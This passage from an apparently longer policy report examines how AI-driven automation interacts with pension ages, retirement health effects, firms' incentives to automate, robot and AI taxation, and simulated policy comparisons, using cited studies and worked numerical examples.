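The results are early and not very precise, since Sanzenbacher uses a 10% threshold for statistical significance rather than the usual, stricter 5%. He warns that cuts in government research spending may have hit exposed occupations for reasons unrelated to AI, which would exaggerate the effect. But a boom in AI start-ups may be creating exposed jobs that will not last, which would hide some of the effect. The finding is compatible with the payroll records showing that experienced workers' employment has held up, because a rise of half a percentage point in the yearly exit rate hardly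 changes total employment.

Sanzenbacher cites his earlier work with Alicia Munnell and Matthew Rutledge, which found that people who lose their jobs involuntarily often retire early. A lower pension age would give them an income sooner, but it would also encourage others to leave jobs that employers still want them to do.

### Health and memory after retirement

People who retire early are often in worse health than those who keep working, but poor health may be the reason they stopped. Researchers therefore compare similar groups when a rule lets one retire earlier than the other. Two such studies reached opposite results for men.

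In Austria, a change in unemployment insurance let older workers in some regions leave work up to three and a half years earlier than workers elsewhere. *Fatal Attraction?* (Kuhn, Wuellrich and Zweimüller, 2010) found that early retirement raised blue-collar men's risk of dying before 67 by about 13% but had no such effect among women. For a short time, some Dutch civil servants could retire earlier than they had expected. *The Causal Effect of Retirement on Mortality* (Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink, 2017) found that early retirement lowered the men's risk of dying within five years by 2.6 percentage points.

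Whether people chose to leave may explain part of the contrast. The Dutch civil servants accepted an offer, while the Austrians left through the unemployment system, some after losing their jobs. The two groups also did different work and had different incomes, so choice can't be the only explanation.

The evidence on dismissals is clearer. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, followed men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs when their employers cut staff. Their death rates were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the first year, and still 10% to 15% higher two decades later. Most of these men were not near retirement, but older workers who lose their jobs to AI resemble them more than they resemble the Dutch civil servants.

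Research on retirement and memory has a similar problem with cause and effect, because failing memory can also lead people to retire. Rohwedder and Willis (2010), in *Mental Retirement*, used differences in pension ages to separate the two effects. They compared people in their early sixties in the United States, England and 11 other European countries, and concluded that early retirement damages memory. Bingley and Martinello (2013), in *Mental Retirement and Schooling*, showed that pension ages are also related to how long people went to school, which affects memory in old age. Taking schooling into account removes a large part of the apparent damage.

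Coe and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Retirement on Cognitive Functioning*, studied Americans whose employers had made them a limited-time offer of early retirement. They found that retirement had no clear effect on the memory and reasoning of white-collar workers and, if anything, improved those of blue-collar workers. Workers could refuse these offers, so the results are weak evidence about people who lose a job at 60 and cannot find another.

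## Can automation pay for a lower pension age?

If automation raised wages by 25%, a country could lower its pension age from 65 to about 57 without cutting anyone's take-home pay, provided its population was not ageing. But people are living longer and having fewer children, and most governments are raising pension ages to limit the cost.

### The pay-as-you-go rule

In a pay-as-you-go system, this year's contributions have to cover this year's pensions:

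contribution rate × wage × workers = replacement rate × wage × retirees

The wage appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

contribution rate = replacement rate × retirees per worker

Suppose everyone starts work at 20 and dies at 85, every generation is the same size, and a pension is half the gross wage. With a pension age of 65, people work for 45 years and spend 20 in retirement, so the contribution rate is 0.5 × 20/45, or 22.2% of wages. With a pension age of 56, they work for 36 years and spend 29 in retirement, and the rate is 0.5 × 29/36, or 40.3%.

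| | Pension age 65 | Pension age 56, wages up 25% | Pension age 56, wages unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross wage | 100 | 125 | 100 |
| Contribution | 22.2 | 50.3 | 40.3 |
| Net pay | 77.8 | 74.7 | 59.7 |
| Pension | 50 | 62.5 | 50 |

If pensions rise with wages, higher productivity doesn't reduce the contribution rate, because the wage cancels out. Workers still pay the higher rate, but out of a larger wage. In the middle column, the larger wage almost offsets the higher rate. Workers end up 4% poorer than before, while pensioners are 25% richer and retire nine years earlier. With a pension age of 57, net pay would be 77.7, almost the same as at the start.

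The country could also share the gain differently. If pensions stayed at 50 while wages rose to 125, the replacement rate would fall to 40%. With a pension age of 56, the contribution rate would be only 32.2% and net pay would rise to 84.7. Some governments partly do this by raising existing pensions only in line with prices, so pensioners can buy as much as before but fall behind people at work.

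The rule depends on the number of people who pay contributions, which automation could reduce. If a tenth of the workers lost their jobs permanently, 40.5 contributors instead of 45 would support 20 retirees, and the contribution rate with a pension age of 65 would rise from 22.2% to 24.7%. Development Asia's *Asia's Graying Workforce* warns that AI could worsen Asian pension systems' problems in this way.

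### When output grows but wages do not

In the last column of the table, the machines produce just as much, but their owners receive the whole gain. To retire at 56, workers then have to pay 40.3% of an unchanged wage, and their net pay falls by almost a quarter. The country can afford the earlier retirement, but a pension system funded from wages can't draw on the owners' gain.

In the earlier example, where wages are 60 units and profits 40, shortening careers to 36 years at the old hourly pay leaves output at 100, but total wages fall to 48 and profits rise to 52. The cost of pensions rises from 13.3 to 19.3, while contributions at the old rate bring in only 10.7.

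A tax of one sixth on profits would supply the missing 8.7. Workers would keep their old net pay, and pensioners would receive their old pensions for nine more years. The owners would have 43.3 left, slightly more than the 40 they started with, though they also have to pay for the machines. The government would face the same difficulties in taxing capital as it would with a basic income. The more of the money came from profits, the less reason there would be to base pensions on past wages. Under full automation there would be no wages to replace, and a pension from 56 would be a basic income paid only to people of that age or older.

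Workers could instead own some of the capital through their pension savings. Suppose a woman starts saving at 20 and wants half her wage from retirement until she dies at 85. Her wage never changes, and her savings earn 3% a year after inflation. She has to save 8% of her pay to retire at 65 and 15% to retire at 56, so a shorter career is expensive with private saving too. But if automation raised the return to 5%, saving 8% would be enough to retire at 56. This would help a 20-year-old with a secure job much more than a 55-year-old, whose savings have already grown at the lower rate for 35 years. It would also help much less for anyone who loses their wage and can no longer save.

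### Why pension ages are rising

In *The backdrop* (Barr, 2025), Nicholas Barr, an economist who has advised the British government on longer working lives, attributes the pressure on pensions to longer lives and lower birth rates. The number of children per woman in OECD countries fell from 3.3 in 1960 to 1.5 in 2023. If people in the example lived to 90 instead of 85, the contribution rate needed for a pension age of 65 would rise from 22.2% to 27.8%. Keeping the rate at 22.2% would mean raising the pension age to about 68 and a half. Barr's similar rule of thumb is that the pension age should rise by eight months for each extra year of life where people work two years for each year of retirement.

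Smaller generations raise the cost of pensions even if nobody lives longer. The OECD expects its member countries to have 52 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age by 2060, almost three times the 1980 ratio. Paying each of them a pension of half the average wage would take 26% of wages, even if everyone of working age had a job.

Denmark has gone furthest in raising its pension age. The age will be 70 for people born in 1971 or later, according to Munnell (2025), in *Denmark Just Raised Its Retirement Age to 70*. The average pension age in the European Union will rise from 64.7 to 66.9 for men and from 64 to 66.6 for women by the late 2060s, according to Euronews' *Retirement ages today vs the future* (2026). In January 2025 China began a 15-year increase from 60 to 63 for men, from 55 to 58 for women in white-collar jobs, and from 50 to 55 for other women.

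Britain is raising its state pension age from 66 to 67. The law sets the next rise, to 68, for 2044 to 2046, but the previous government planned to bring it forward to between 2037 and 2039. In September 2026 a minister, asked about those dates in the House of Lords, said the present government would first consider the issue in its pension age review (UK Parliament, *State Retirement Pensions*, 2026). In December, IBTimes UK reported that the review was considering 2037 (*UK State Pension Age Could Rise to 68 by 2037 Under Review*, 2026).

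France has suspended a 2023 reform that would gradually raise the legal age for claiming a pension to 64. The government agreed to the suspension in a deal with the Socialists over the 2026 social security budget. It took effect on 1 September 2026 (MoneyVox, *Retraites : pourrez-vous partir plus tôt grâce à la suspension de la réforme*, 2026) and will last until early 2028 (Lilley, *Who is affected by France’s pension reform suspension*, 2026). It lets 3.5 million people born between 1964 and 1968 retire three months earlier on average (Aqui, *Suspension réforme retraites*). The head of the national pension fund expects nearly 70,000 additional retirees in 2026 as a result (RTL, *70.000 néo-retraités supplémentaires*, 2026).

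In November the French Senate voted to restore the reform, against the government's wishes. Yehaiten's *Retraite à 64 ans* (2026) calls the vote mainly symbolic, because the National Assembly was unlikely to agree. On 26 November a joint committee of the two chambers failed to agree on a text, and the budget bill went back to the Assembly (LCP, *Budget de la Sécu*). The suspension remains law unless the final budget ends it.

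Pierre Moscovici, a former head of the French national audit office, told the broadcaster Public Sénat that the pension deficit would grow from €6 billion now to between €30 billion and €40 billion by 2050. He would rather raise the required number of contribution years than the legal retirement age. That would delay retirement mainly for people who started work late, such as university graduates, and much less for people who started at 18.

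The shortfall is closer in the United States. Social Security paid $1.60 trillion in 2025 to about 70 million people, including survivors and people with disabilities, and 185 million people paid payroll tax (Rainey, 2026, *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032*). That is 0.38 beneficiaries per contributor. The tax takes 12.4% of wages up to a ceiling and brought in $1.32 trillion. To cover the whole cost from payroll tax alone, the rate would have had to be about 15%.

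Reserves fill most of the gap for now. Costs have exceeded tax revenue since 2010 and total revenue since 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security*. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that the retirement fund will run out in the last quarter of 2032, and that pensions will then fall by 22% unless Congress acts. Together, the retirement and disability funds would last until 2034, when income would cover 83% of costs, falling to 65% by 2100.

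Social Security's combined shortfall over the next 75 years equals 4.42% of taxable wages. The estimate a year earlier was 3.82%, and the trustees have since lowered their forecasts of births and immigration. If Congress closed the gap by raising the payroll tax, wages would have to rise by roughly 5% to leave workers no worse off. AI could plausibly raise wages that much, but the gain would be used up keeping the pension age at 67, leaving nothing to lower it.

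### The Trades Union Congress proposal

In 2017 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, argued in *Shaping Our Digital Future* that the income gains from AI, robots and other digital technology should be used to stop planned increases in the state pension age. The government had announced that July that it wanted to bring forward the rise to 68. Godfrey, in *AI-related GDP gains should mean state pension age reduction*, gives the expected gain as a 10% boost to GDP by 2030. Cancelling the increases would have kept the pension age from rising, but would not have reduced it, as her headline suggests.

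That makes the proposal much cheaper than retirement at 56. In the example, pensions take 19.1% of wages if the pension age is 67 and 17.7% if it is 68. A wage rise of 1.8%, less than a fifth of the gain the TUC had in mind, makes up the difference in net pay. Wages would rise that much in less than five years even if they grew by only 0.4% a year, the rate of British productivity growth in the decade before 2019.

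The main weakness in this argument is that the gain from automation may not reach wages or the Treasury at all. The government would also need some of the money for other public services, and if people kept living longer, it would have to keep finding money for extra years of pensions. The British review is again considering the dates that the TUC opposed, so ministers will have to decide how much future growth to count on.

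### Does AI replace the workers an ageing society lacks?

Kovalenko's *ОЕСР* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of OECD research, reports that ageing could reduce growth in income per head by up to 0.8 percentage points a year in some member countries over the coming decades. AI could add up to one point a year for the next ten years if it spreads as fast as earlier digital technology. One point a year compounds to about 10.5% over a decade. If wages rose by that much and the population did not age, the country in the example could lower its pension age from 65 to about 61. If ageing reduced growth by the full 0.8 points, incomes after ten years would be only about 2% higher than without either ageing or AI.

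Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, said in October 2026 that AI could help offset Asia's shrinking workforce if countries across the region adopt it evenly, according to AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026).

But national totals can hide a shortage of particular workers. Rees (2026), in the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Old workers, young machines*, concludes that AI and robots could offset the economic effects of an ageing workforce, depending on which industries are ageing. Machines can most easily replace people in industries with younger staff, such as finance. They can take over less of the work in agriculture and health care, which employ many people and have older workforces.

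Suppose a town has 100 bank employees and 100 carers. Over ten years, 10 of the bank employees and 30 of the carers retire, and no young people are available to replace them. In the same period, machines take over the work of 35 bank employees and 5 carers. In total, 40 people have retired and machines have replaced 40, but the bank has 25 people too many and the care homes are 25 short.

A lower pension age for everyone would make this worse, because more of the carers are close to retirement. Over time, higher pay could attract young people into care instead of banking, but it is harder to move a 50-year-old bank employee into care. American payroll data already show young people's employment shifting towards occupations less exposed to AI, though AI may not be the only reason.

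The OECD paper *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies* supports Rees. In its data on individual workers, which come from an international survey of adult skills, exposure to automation falls quickly with age. Barr adds that AI will take over many routine tasks but that teamwork and emotional engagement need people, and he thinks older workers are often better at these.

An older worker may be less likely to have a job that a machine can do, but still lose more if a machine takes it over. *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (2025) cites research showing that automation and digitalisation have historically hurt older workers more than others, and that they recover less well from shocks such as losing a job.

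### Who gains when some people die earlier?

Averages also hide large differences in how long people draw a pension. Munnell reports estimates that American men who have reached 62 can expect to live to about 77 if they are in the lowest-earning fifth and about 88 if they are in the highest. The real gap is probably wider, since the figures leave out people who received disability insurance. The gap also grew between men born in 1930 and men born in 1960, as life expectancy rose more than twice as much in the top fifth as in the bottom fifth.

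With a pension age of 67, the poorer man has ten years of retirement and the richer one 21. Raising the age to 70 shortens the first man's retirement by 30% and the second's by 14%. Lowering it to 64 lengthens them by the same percentages, so a lower pension age gives people who die early the largest proportional increase in retirement time.

It does not narrow the financial gap between them. The next table returns to the first example, in which the average person dies at 85, and shows what two men with the same wage pay in and get out, measured in years of gross wages.

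| | Pays, pension age 65 | Receives | Pays, pension age 56 | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies at 77 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Dies at 88 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

Lowering the pension age raises each man's contributions and total pension by the same amount, so the first man still loses four years' wages and the second still gains one and a half. A man who dies at 60 loses more with the lower pension age, because he pays the higher contributions for 36 years and draws a pension for only four. To stop short-lived people from subsidising long-lived ones, a government has to change the pension formula or let some people retire earlier than others.

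Munnell concludes that the United States can't copy Denmark, where incomes are much more equal. She cites proposals to make only the top fifth of earners wait until 70 and leave low earners at 67. In Britain, Barr puts the gap in life expectancy between richer and poorer men at ten years. A committee of MPs found that some people would lose out badly from the current rise in the pension age to 67, according to East Anglia Bylines' *Raising the state pension age* (2026).

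### Flexible, partial and occupation-based pensions

Barr argues that the purpose of retirement has changed. Early pension systems removed older workers whom employers considered unproductive, so it made sense for everyone to stop work completely at a fixed age. Now that retirement is a way of dividing adult life between work and leisure, he sees good reasons to let people choose when to retire and how fully.

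A *flexible pension* lets people claim early in return for a smaller payment. Someone in the example who stops at 60 has contributed for 40 years instead of 45 and will draw a pension for 25 years instead of 20. To break even, the system must pay her 36 a year instead of 50. On average this costs other people nothing, unless those who claim early are mostly in poor health. But the people who most need to stop early are often the least able to afford it. A low-paid cleaner with bad knees, for example, may be unable to live on 72% of an already small pension.

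A *partial pension* lets people work part time while drawing part of their pension. Someone who works full time until 60, then works half time and draws half a pension until 70, pays the same total contributions and receives the same total pension as if she had stopped working at 65. This suits health care particularly well, because hospitals can keep experienced nurses for half the week instead of losing them.

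Governments can also pay a full pension early to people with long careers, as Germany has done since 2014 for those with 45 years of contributions. People who start work young tend to earn less, so Barr considers this one way to help low earners. The policy doesn't help people whose careers have gaps because of unemployment, illness or caring for relatives. Barr also suggests early pensions for people with serious chronic illness, and tying the pension age to the life expectancy of lower-income groups instead of the whole population's.

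An *occupation-based pension* sets a lower age for particular jobs. Moscovici, for example, wants the French system to take account of physically hard work. Somebody has to decide which jobs count, and people who spent 15 years on building sites before moving to an office are hard to classify. Machines also change the jobs. A lifting device can make nursing easier on the back, but the nurses' union would have little reason to give up the lower pension age.

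Rees's findings make the choice harder. Many of the workers with a good claim to retire early are in care and farming, where the workforce is already old and machines can replace few of them. A lower pension age for AI-exposed occupations would let people retire from work that machines can do, but it would favour industries such as finance. Staff there are younger, and a pension at 60 would come decades too late for many who lose their jobs. The proposal to make high earners work until 70 has a similar drawback, because it would keep well-paid bankers at work longest.

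A partial pension avoids some of this, because people can reduce their hours without leaving altogether. Barr notes that flexible retirement has wide support but has not happened on a large scale. One likely reason is that two half-time employees cost more to recruit, train and equip than one full-time employee. A hospital that can't find enough nurses may accept the extra cost, but an insurance company with more clerks than it needs has no reason to.

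## How does each policy change a firm's reasons to automate?

A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine does the same task more cheaply. A 32-hour week at the old weekly pay makes workers more expensive immediately, and earlier retirement makes them more expensive gradually. The effect of a basic income depends on the job and on who pays for the basic income. When many firms automate at once, they may lose customers, which is one reason some economists want to tax automation.

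### A packer and a machine

A packer costs a warehouse €20 an hour. The warehouse could rent a machine for €66 an hour that packs as much as three people, which comes to €22 for each hour of a packer's work. Bastani and colleagues use this kind of comparison in their model of the European economy. The machine is cheaper if

R / A_K < W / A_L

where R is the hourly cost of the machine, W is the hourly cost of the worker, and A_K and A_L are the amounts of work each does in an hour. At €22 against €20, the packer keeps her job.

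A 32-hour week at the old weekly pay raises the packer's hourly cost by 25%, to €25, which makes the machine cheaper than her labour. She can keep her job if she packs at least 14% more per hour, because the cost of what she used to pack in an hour then falls to €22. If her weekly pay falls in line with her hours, the comparison hardly changes.

Earlier retirement makes workers scarcer, so employers have to compete harder for those who remain. It also raises pension contributions, from 22.2% to 40.3% of wages in the earlier example of a pension age of 56. If employers had to raise gross pay enough to restore take-home pay, the packer would cost about €26 an hour. In practice, workers would probably bear part of the increase. A retirement is also a convenient moment to automate, because the firm doesn't have to dismiss anyone and would otherwise have to recruit and train a successor.

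A basic income lets people refuse work they dislike. If night-shift packers ask for €23 rather than €20, the warehouse rents a machine to replace them. People might also accept lower pay for work they enjoy, which would make automating it less attractive. Recipients in the German trial did not hold out for noticeably higher pay, but a permanent payment could have a larger effect. Funding the basic income with a tax on wages can add to a firm's reasons to automate by making workers more expensive, while a tax on machines reduces them.

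Machines may also become more expensive if every firm wants them at once. Bastani and colleagues assume that automating a task at first saves 20% of its cost. If the economy's stock of machines cannot grow, competition for them cuts the saving to 3% or 4%, and wages fall by 9% to 10% as displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks. A policy that raises labour costs everywhere would therefore cause less automation in its first years than the single-warehouse example suggests.

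### The AI Layoff Trap

The packer's wages pay for goods that other firms sell. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a group of identical firms whose workers are also their customers. Each firm decides what share of its tasks to automate with AI. The values below keep the proportions of one of the paper's examples, with the wage set at €20.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
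|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing firms | 7 |
| w | Wage for a task | €20 |
| c | Cost of AI for the same task | €6 |
| s = w − c | Saving from automating the task | €14 |
| λ | Share of income that workers spend on these firms' products | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Sales that the firms together lose for each automated task | €7 |
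| k | How fast tasks become harder to automate | €20 |

Suppose one firm automates a task and saves €14. The displaced worker recovers €6 of her €20 wage and loses the other €14. She would have spent half of that, €7, on the seven firms' products. The firms share the market equally, so the one that dismissed her loses only €1 of revenue, and its six rivals lose the other €6.

The firm's net gain is €13, less the cost of fitting AI into the task. That cost rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to €20 for the hardest, so the firm stops when it reaches €13, after automating 65% of its tasks. If all seven firms decided together, they would count the whole €7 of lost sales and stop at 35%. As long as both shares lie between 0 and 1, the general formulas are

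share automated by competing firms = (s − ℓ/N) / k

share that maximises the firms' joint profit = (s − ℓ) / k

excess automation = ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

With these numbers, the excess is 30 percentage points. The excess grows with the number of firms because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it automates no more than is best for its own profits.

Firms automate only if the number of firms, N, is above a threshold, N* = ℓ/s. Here the threshold is 0.5, so firms will automate however many there are. If AI cost €17 per task instead of €6, the saving would fall to €3 and the threshold would rise to 2.3. With two firms, each would lose €3.50 of its own sales for every task it automated, which is more than the saving, so neither would automate. With three, each would lose only €2.33, so all of them would automate.

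| | Tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Workers' average income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | – | €20.00 |
| Firms decide together | 35% | +€1.23 | €15.10 |
| Firms compete | 65% | +€0.33 | €10.90 |

The profit and income figures are averages over all tasks, and the income includes what displaced workers recover. Competition leaves both owners and workers with less money than they would have if all the firms automated less. A promise among the firms to hold back wouldn't solve this, because each firm makes the most profit by automating 65% of its tasks, whatever its rivals do.

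### Why a basic income does not change the decision

A basic income funded from general revenue gives customers more to spend, so all seven firms sell more. But because people receive the same amount whether or not they have a job, automating one more task still saves the firm €14 and costs it €1 in sales, so the threshold and the excess stay the same. A tax on profits doesn't change them either, since a firm that keeps 75% of its profit still earns the most by automating 65% of its tasks.

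Wage insurance pays only people who have lost income, so it raises η, the share of lost wages that workers recover. If η rose from 30% to 65%, each automated task would cost the firms €3.50 in sales instead of €7, and the threshold would halve. In this model, firms would then automate slightly more, 67.5% of tasks instead of 65%. But because automation would be less harmful, the jointly best share would rise by more, from 35% to 52.5%, and the excess would fall from 30 points to 15.

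A tax on each automated task does reduce automation. If the tax equals the loss a firm imposes on its rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N), or €6 here, the firm's net gain falls from €13 to €7 and it stops automating at 35%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. If that helped displaced workers get better jobs, η would rise and the tax could come down.

Giving workers a share of profits helps only a little. Even if they received all the profits, the excess would fall from 30 points to about 26, because they would spend half of that money elsewhere.

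Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say these results apply to a basic income as they model it, not to every design. If a basic income replaced unemployment benefits, for example, people who lost their jobs would recover less of their wages, and the excess would grow. In a version of the model where new firms can enter the market, the extra spending attracts competitors, which also increases the excess.

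### What the result depends on

In the model, firms automate too much only if displaced workers lose income. If new jobs restored their whole wage, η would be 1 and there would be no excess automation. If they moved into better-paid work, firms would automate too little, because most of the extra spending would go to rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect η to stay below 1 because past layoffs have usually caused large and lasting losses of earnings.

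The result also depends on owners spending a smaller share of their income on the firms' products than workers do. The basic model assumes owners spend nothing on them. If they spent half their profits on them, the excess would again fall to about 26 points. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model of one industry understates the problem, because layoffs reduce sales in other industries too. But owners who buy nothing from these seven firms may still buy from other industries or pay for new data centres, whose builders have wages to spend, so the national loss could be larger or smaller than the model's estimate.

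Flexible wages reduce excess automation but don't eliminate it. As wages fall, AI saves firms less, but each firm still ignores most of the sales its rivals lose when it automates. If AI also raises output, the excess grows, since every firm hopes to take customers from the others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that money then buys more as prices fall, and that their measure of welfare leaves this out. The same omission affects the basic model, where firms make as much as before and sell it for less. The claim that everyone loses is therefore about money incomes, and it may not hold for what people can buy.

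Nobody has observed the trap yet. Its distinctive sign would be a drop in profits alongside mass layoffs, and layoffs have not been large or fast enough to cause that drop.

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, reach a different conclusion about policy because they assume firms pay for AI differently. In their model, a local business such as a law office can keep a team of specialists, whose salaries it pays whether sales are high or low, or replace part of the team with AI from an outside supplier that charges by use. The team improves the service, so the firm keeps more of each euro of sales after paying for AI.

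Suppose a firm keeps 90 cents of each euro of sales, before salaries, with a full team and 70 cents without one, and automating saves €100,000 in salaries. The team is worth keeping if sales exceed €500,000, because the extra 20 cents per euro then adds up to more than the salaries. Each firm's sales might be €600,000 if every local firm keeps its team, because the employees spend their wages locally, and €400,000 if all the firms automate. Either situation can last because no firm would gain by switching alone, although every firm earns more in the first.

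A permanent tax is unnecessary in this case. Firms that have automated could pay a temporary subsidy to those that keep or rebuild their teams, ending once the teams were back. Flexible wages and local ownership of firms don't remove the problem, because the fees for AI still leave the region. Banerjee and Wang do not study a basic income, but one funded by national taxes could also matter. If it raised sales per firm in a poor region from €400,000 to €550,000, teams would pay for themselves again. In a rich region, the taxes could have the opposite effect.

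### Does costly or scarce labour speed up automation?

In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries whose populations aged faster installed more industrial robots. Ageing accounts for about 35% of the differences in robot adoption between countries. The effect is strongest in industries that rely on middle-aged workers and have many tasks that robots can do.

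Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding gives weaker support for a link between early retirement and automation than it first appears to. They attribute robot adoption to a shortage of middle-aged people for manual production work, but a lower pension age removes older people from the workforce. That would create the same shortage only where the retirees do manual production work or younger people leave it to fill the retirees' jobs.

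A sudden loss of workers is a more direct test. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) cites two studies in which firms responded to changes in the supply of labour by automating more or less. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) examined the end of the bracero programme, which had brought hundreds of thousands of Mexican seasonal workers to American farms until 1964. Farm wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers than in other states. Tomato growers switched to harvesting machines, while growers of some crops that machines could not yet pick produced less. Lewis (2011) found that American factories adopted less automation machinery in areas that received more low-skilled immigrants.

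The farm study suggests that early retirement would lead firms to automate jobs that machines can already do and to produce less where the work still needs people. A warehouse might replace its retired packers with machines, but a care home that lost its carers would have to take fewer residents.

Minimum wage increases are closer to a shorter week at the old weekly pay, since both raise the cost of an hour of work by law. *People versus Machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) found that increases in American minimum wages reduced the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that machines could easily take over. *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs* (Aaronson and Phelan, 2019) found losses in low-paid jobs built on routine mental tasks, such as cashier work, but not in those built on routine manual tasks. Growth in other low-paid jobs offset most of the losses.

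Both studies measure jobs, not what machines employers bought, so some of the losses may have causes other than automation. Still, employment fell most where a substitute was available, which fits the packer's case. AI is now making substitutes available for better-paid office work, where a minimum wage has no effect but a 32-hour week at the old pay would raise costs just as much.

### When is a tax on automation efficient?

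A firm deciding whether to automate compares the cost of the machine with the worker's wage. The country gains only if the machine costs less than the worker's time is worth in its best other use. Suppose a packer earns €20 an hour and a machine can do her work for €12. The firm saves €8 an hour by replacing her. If she finds another job at €14, her new wage and the firm's saving add up to €22, so the government could make up her lost pay from the saving and have €2 left over. If she finds no job and values her free hour at €5, the total falls to €13. The firm would still replace her, but the country would be better off if it did not.

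Taxes can widen the gap between the firm's costs and society's. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective American tax at 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. As a rough illustration, if these rates were simple surcharges, a packer who costs €20 before tax would cost the firm €25.10, and a machine that costs €22 before tax would cost it €23.10. The firm would choose the machine even though it uses more resources.

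*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that replacing the US taxes of the 2010s with the best combination of labour and capital taxes would raise employment by about 4% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. If such a reform is impossible, a tax on automation can help. Automating the tasks that firms only just find worth automating adds little to productivity but still displaces workers, so giving up that automation reduces output only slightly. A government could also lower the tax on labour, as France did alongside its 35-hour week.

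Governments might also tax automation to reduce inequality. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2019) finds that if the tax system pays everyone an equal lump sum, in effect a basic income, taxing robots is worthwhile under partial automation because it supports the wages of people who do routine work. Under full automation, those people no longer earn wages, so the tax only makes production less efficient. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a later version in which the best robot tax falls to zero as the workers who could not change occupation retire. A lower pension age for those workers would make the tax reach zero sooner.

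In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the right policy depends on whose wages AI lowers. The model has office workers and manual workers, and the government wants to help the group that earns less. But better-paid people can work fewer hours, report the same income as the lower-paid group and receive the same help.

Suppose office work pays €30 an hour and manual work €20. A manual worker earns €800 in a 40-hour week, and an office worker can earn the same in about 27 hours. If AI lowers office pay to €25, she needs 32 hours, so cutting her hours to earn only €800 becomes less attractive and the government can redistribute more. At this stage, the best policy is to subsidise AI and tax traditional capital such as buildings and assembly lines.

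The recommendation reverses once AI has pushed office pay below manual pay. If office work pays €15 an hour and manual work €25, a manual worker can match an office worker's weekly €600 in 24 hours. If AI lowers office pay to €12.50, he can match the office worker's new weekly pay of €500 in only 20 hours. AI therefore makes redistribution harder, so the government should tax AI and subsidise traditional capital and manual work. Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as when office workers begin to consider manual jobs, although nobody in the model can change occupation. A basic income does not alter this result, because everyone receives the same payment and relative wages do not change.

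A government can also respond through taxes on work. According to Bastani and colleagues, *Automation and Optimal Taxation* (Kleven and Zidar, 2026) shows that automation calls for more progressive taxes on labour. Its theory also starts from the division of work into tasks. Lower taxes on low wages would make the packer cheaper relative to the machine. Higher taxes on high wages could encourage firms to automate well-paid office work if employees passed part of the tax on to their employers.

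### The output that a tax gives up

Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, find that the best robot tax for the United States is zero. In their model, a robot tax reduces investment, and over time this harm outweighs the benefit of redistribution. Where machines can easily replace unskilled workers, they would instead raise the tax on consumption and give the money to those who lose their jobs. Unlike Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, they look at the long run, so a robot tax could still help while many workers are losing income, even if it is harmful as a permanent policy.

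A tax on automation is also hard to design. It is easy to count employees but not the tasks that software has taken over. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers a tax on firms' use of AI, which would put a small price on replacing people. If it covered only AI bought from outside suppliers, large firms could avoid it by building their own, so the paper suggests adding a tax on data centres. But a tax on all use would also apply when a nurse uses AI to finish her paperwork sooner, which replaces nobody. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxing labour and capital equally as an alternative to a robot tax. Nobody would then need to identify which tasks a machine had taken over. If a country taxes automation alone, firms may also move the work abroad, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge.

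Holding automation back costs more as machines improve. Suppose the packer earns €20 an hour and the machine that could replace her costs €3 an hour instead of €12. Keeping her in work then takes a tax of more than €17 an hour. Without the tax, the firm replaces her and saves €17 an hour. If the government passed all of that on to her, she would have €17 and a free hour that she values at €5, a total of €22 compared with her €20 wage. If the firm's owners kept the saving, she would have only the free hour.

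## What happens when the policies are compared in one model?

Trials and past reforms usually test one policy at a time, in different countries and decades, so their results are hard to compare. *Exploring policy responses to labour-saving technologies* (D'Alessandro, Distefano and colleagues, 2025) simulates a basic income, a shorter week and a job guarantee in the same model of the French economy up to 2050. The job guarantee reduces unemployment and inequality the most, while only the shorter week improves the public finances. Much of this ranking follows from the model's assumptions about the limits on output and who pays.

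### An economy driven by demand

In the EUROGREEN model, firms produce roughly what households, governments, investors and foreign customers want to buy. Nothing ensures that producing this much will employ everyone who wants a job. Suppose customers buy goods that take 3,500 hours a week to make, enough for 100 jobs of 35 hours. If machines reduce the work to 3,150 hours and sales don't grow, ten people lose their jobs. If the week then shortens to 30 hours, there is enough work for 105 jobs.

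Each period, an industry may discover a technology that saves labour, materials or both. It chooses the cheapest technology available and installs it gradually as old equipment is replaced. Discoveries are partly random, so D'Alessandro and colleagues ran each scenario 500 times and report the median.

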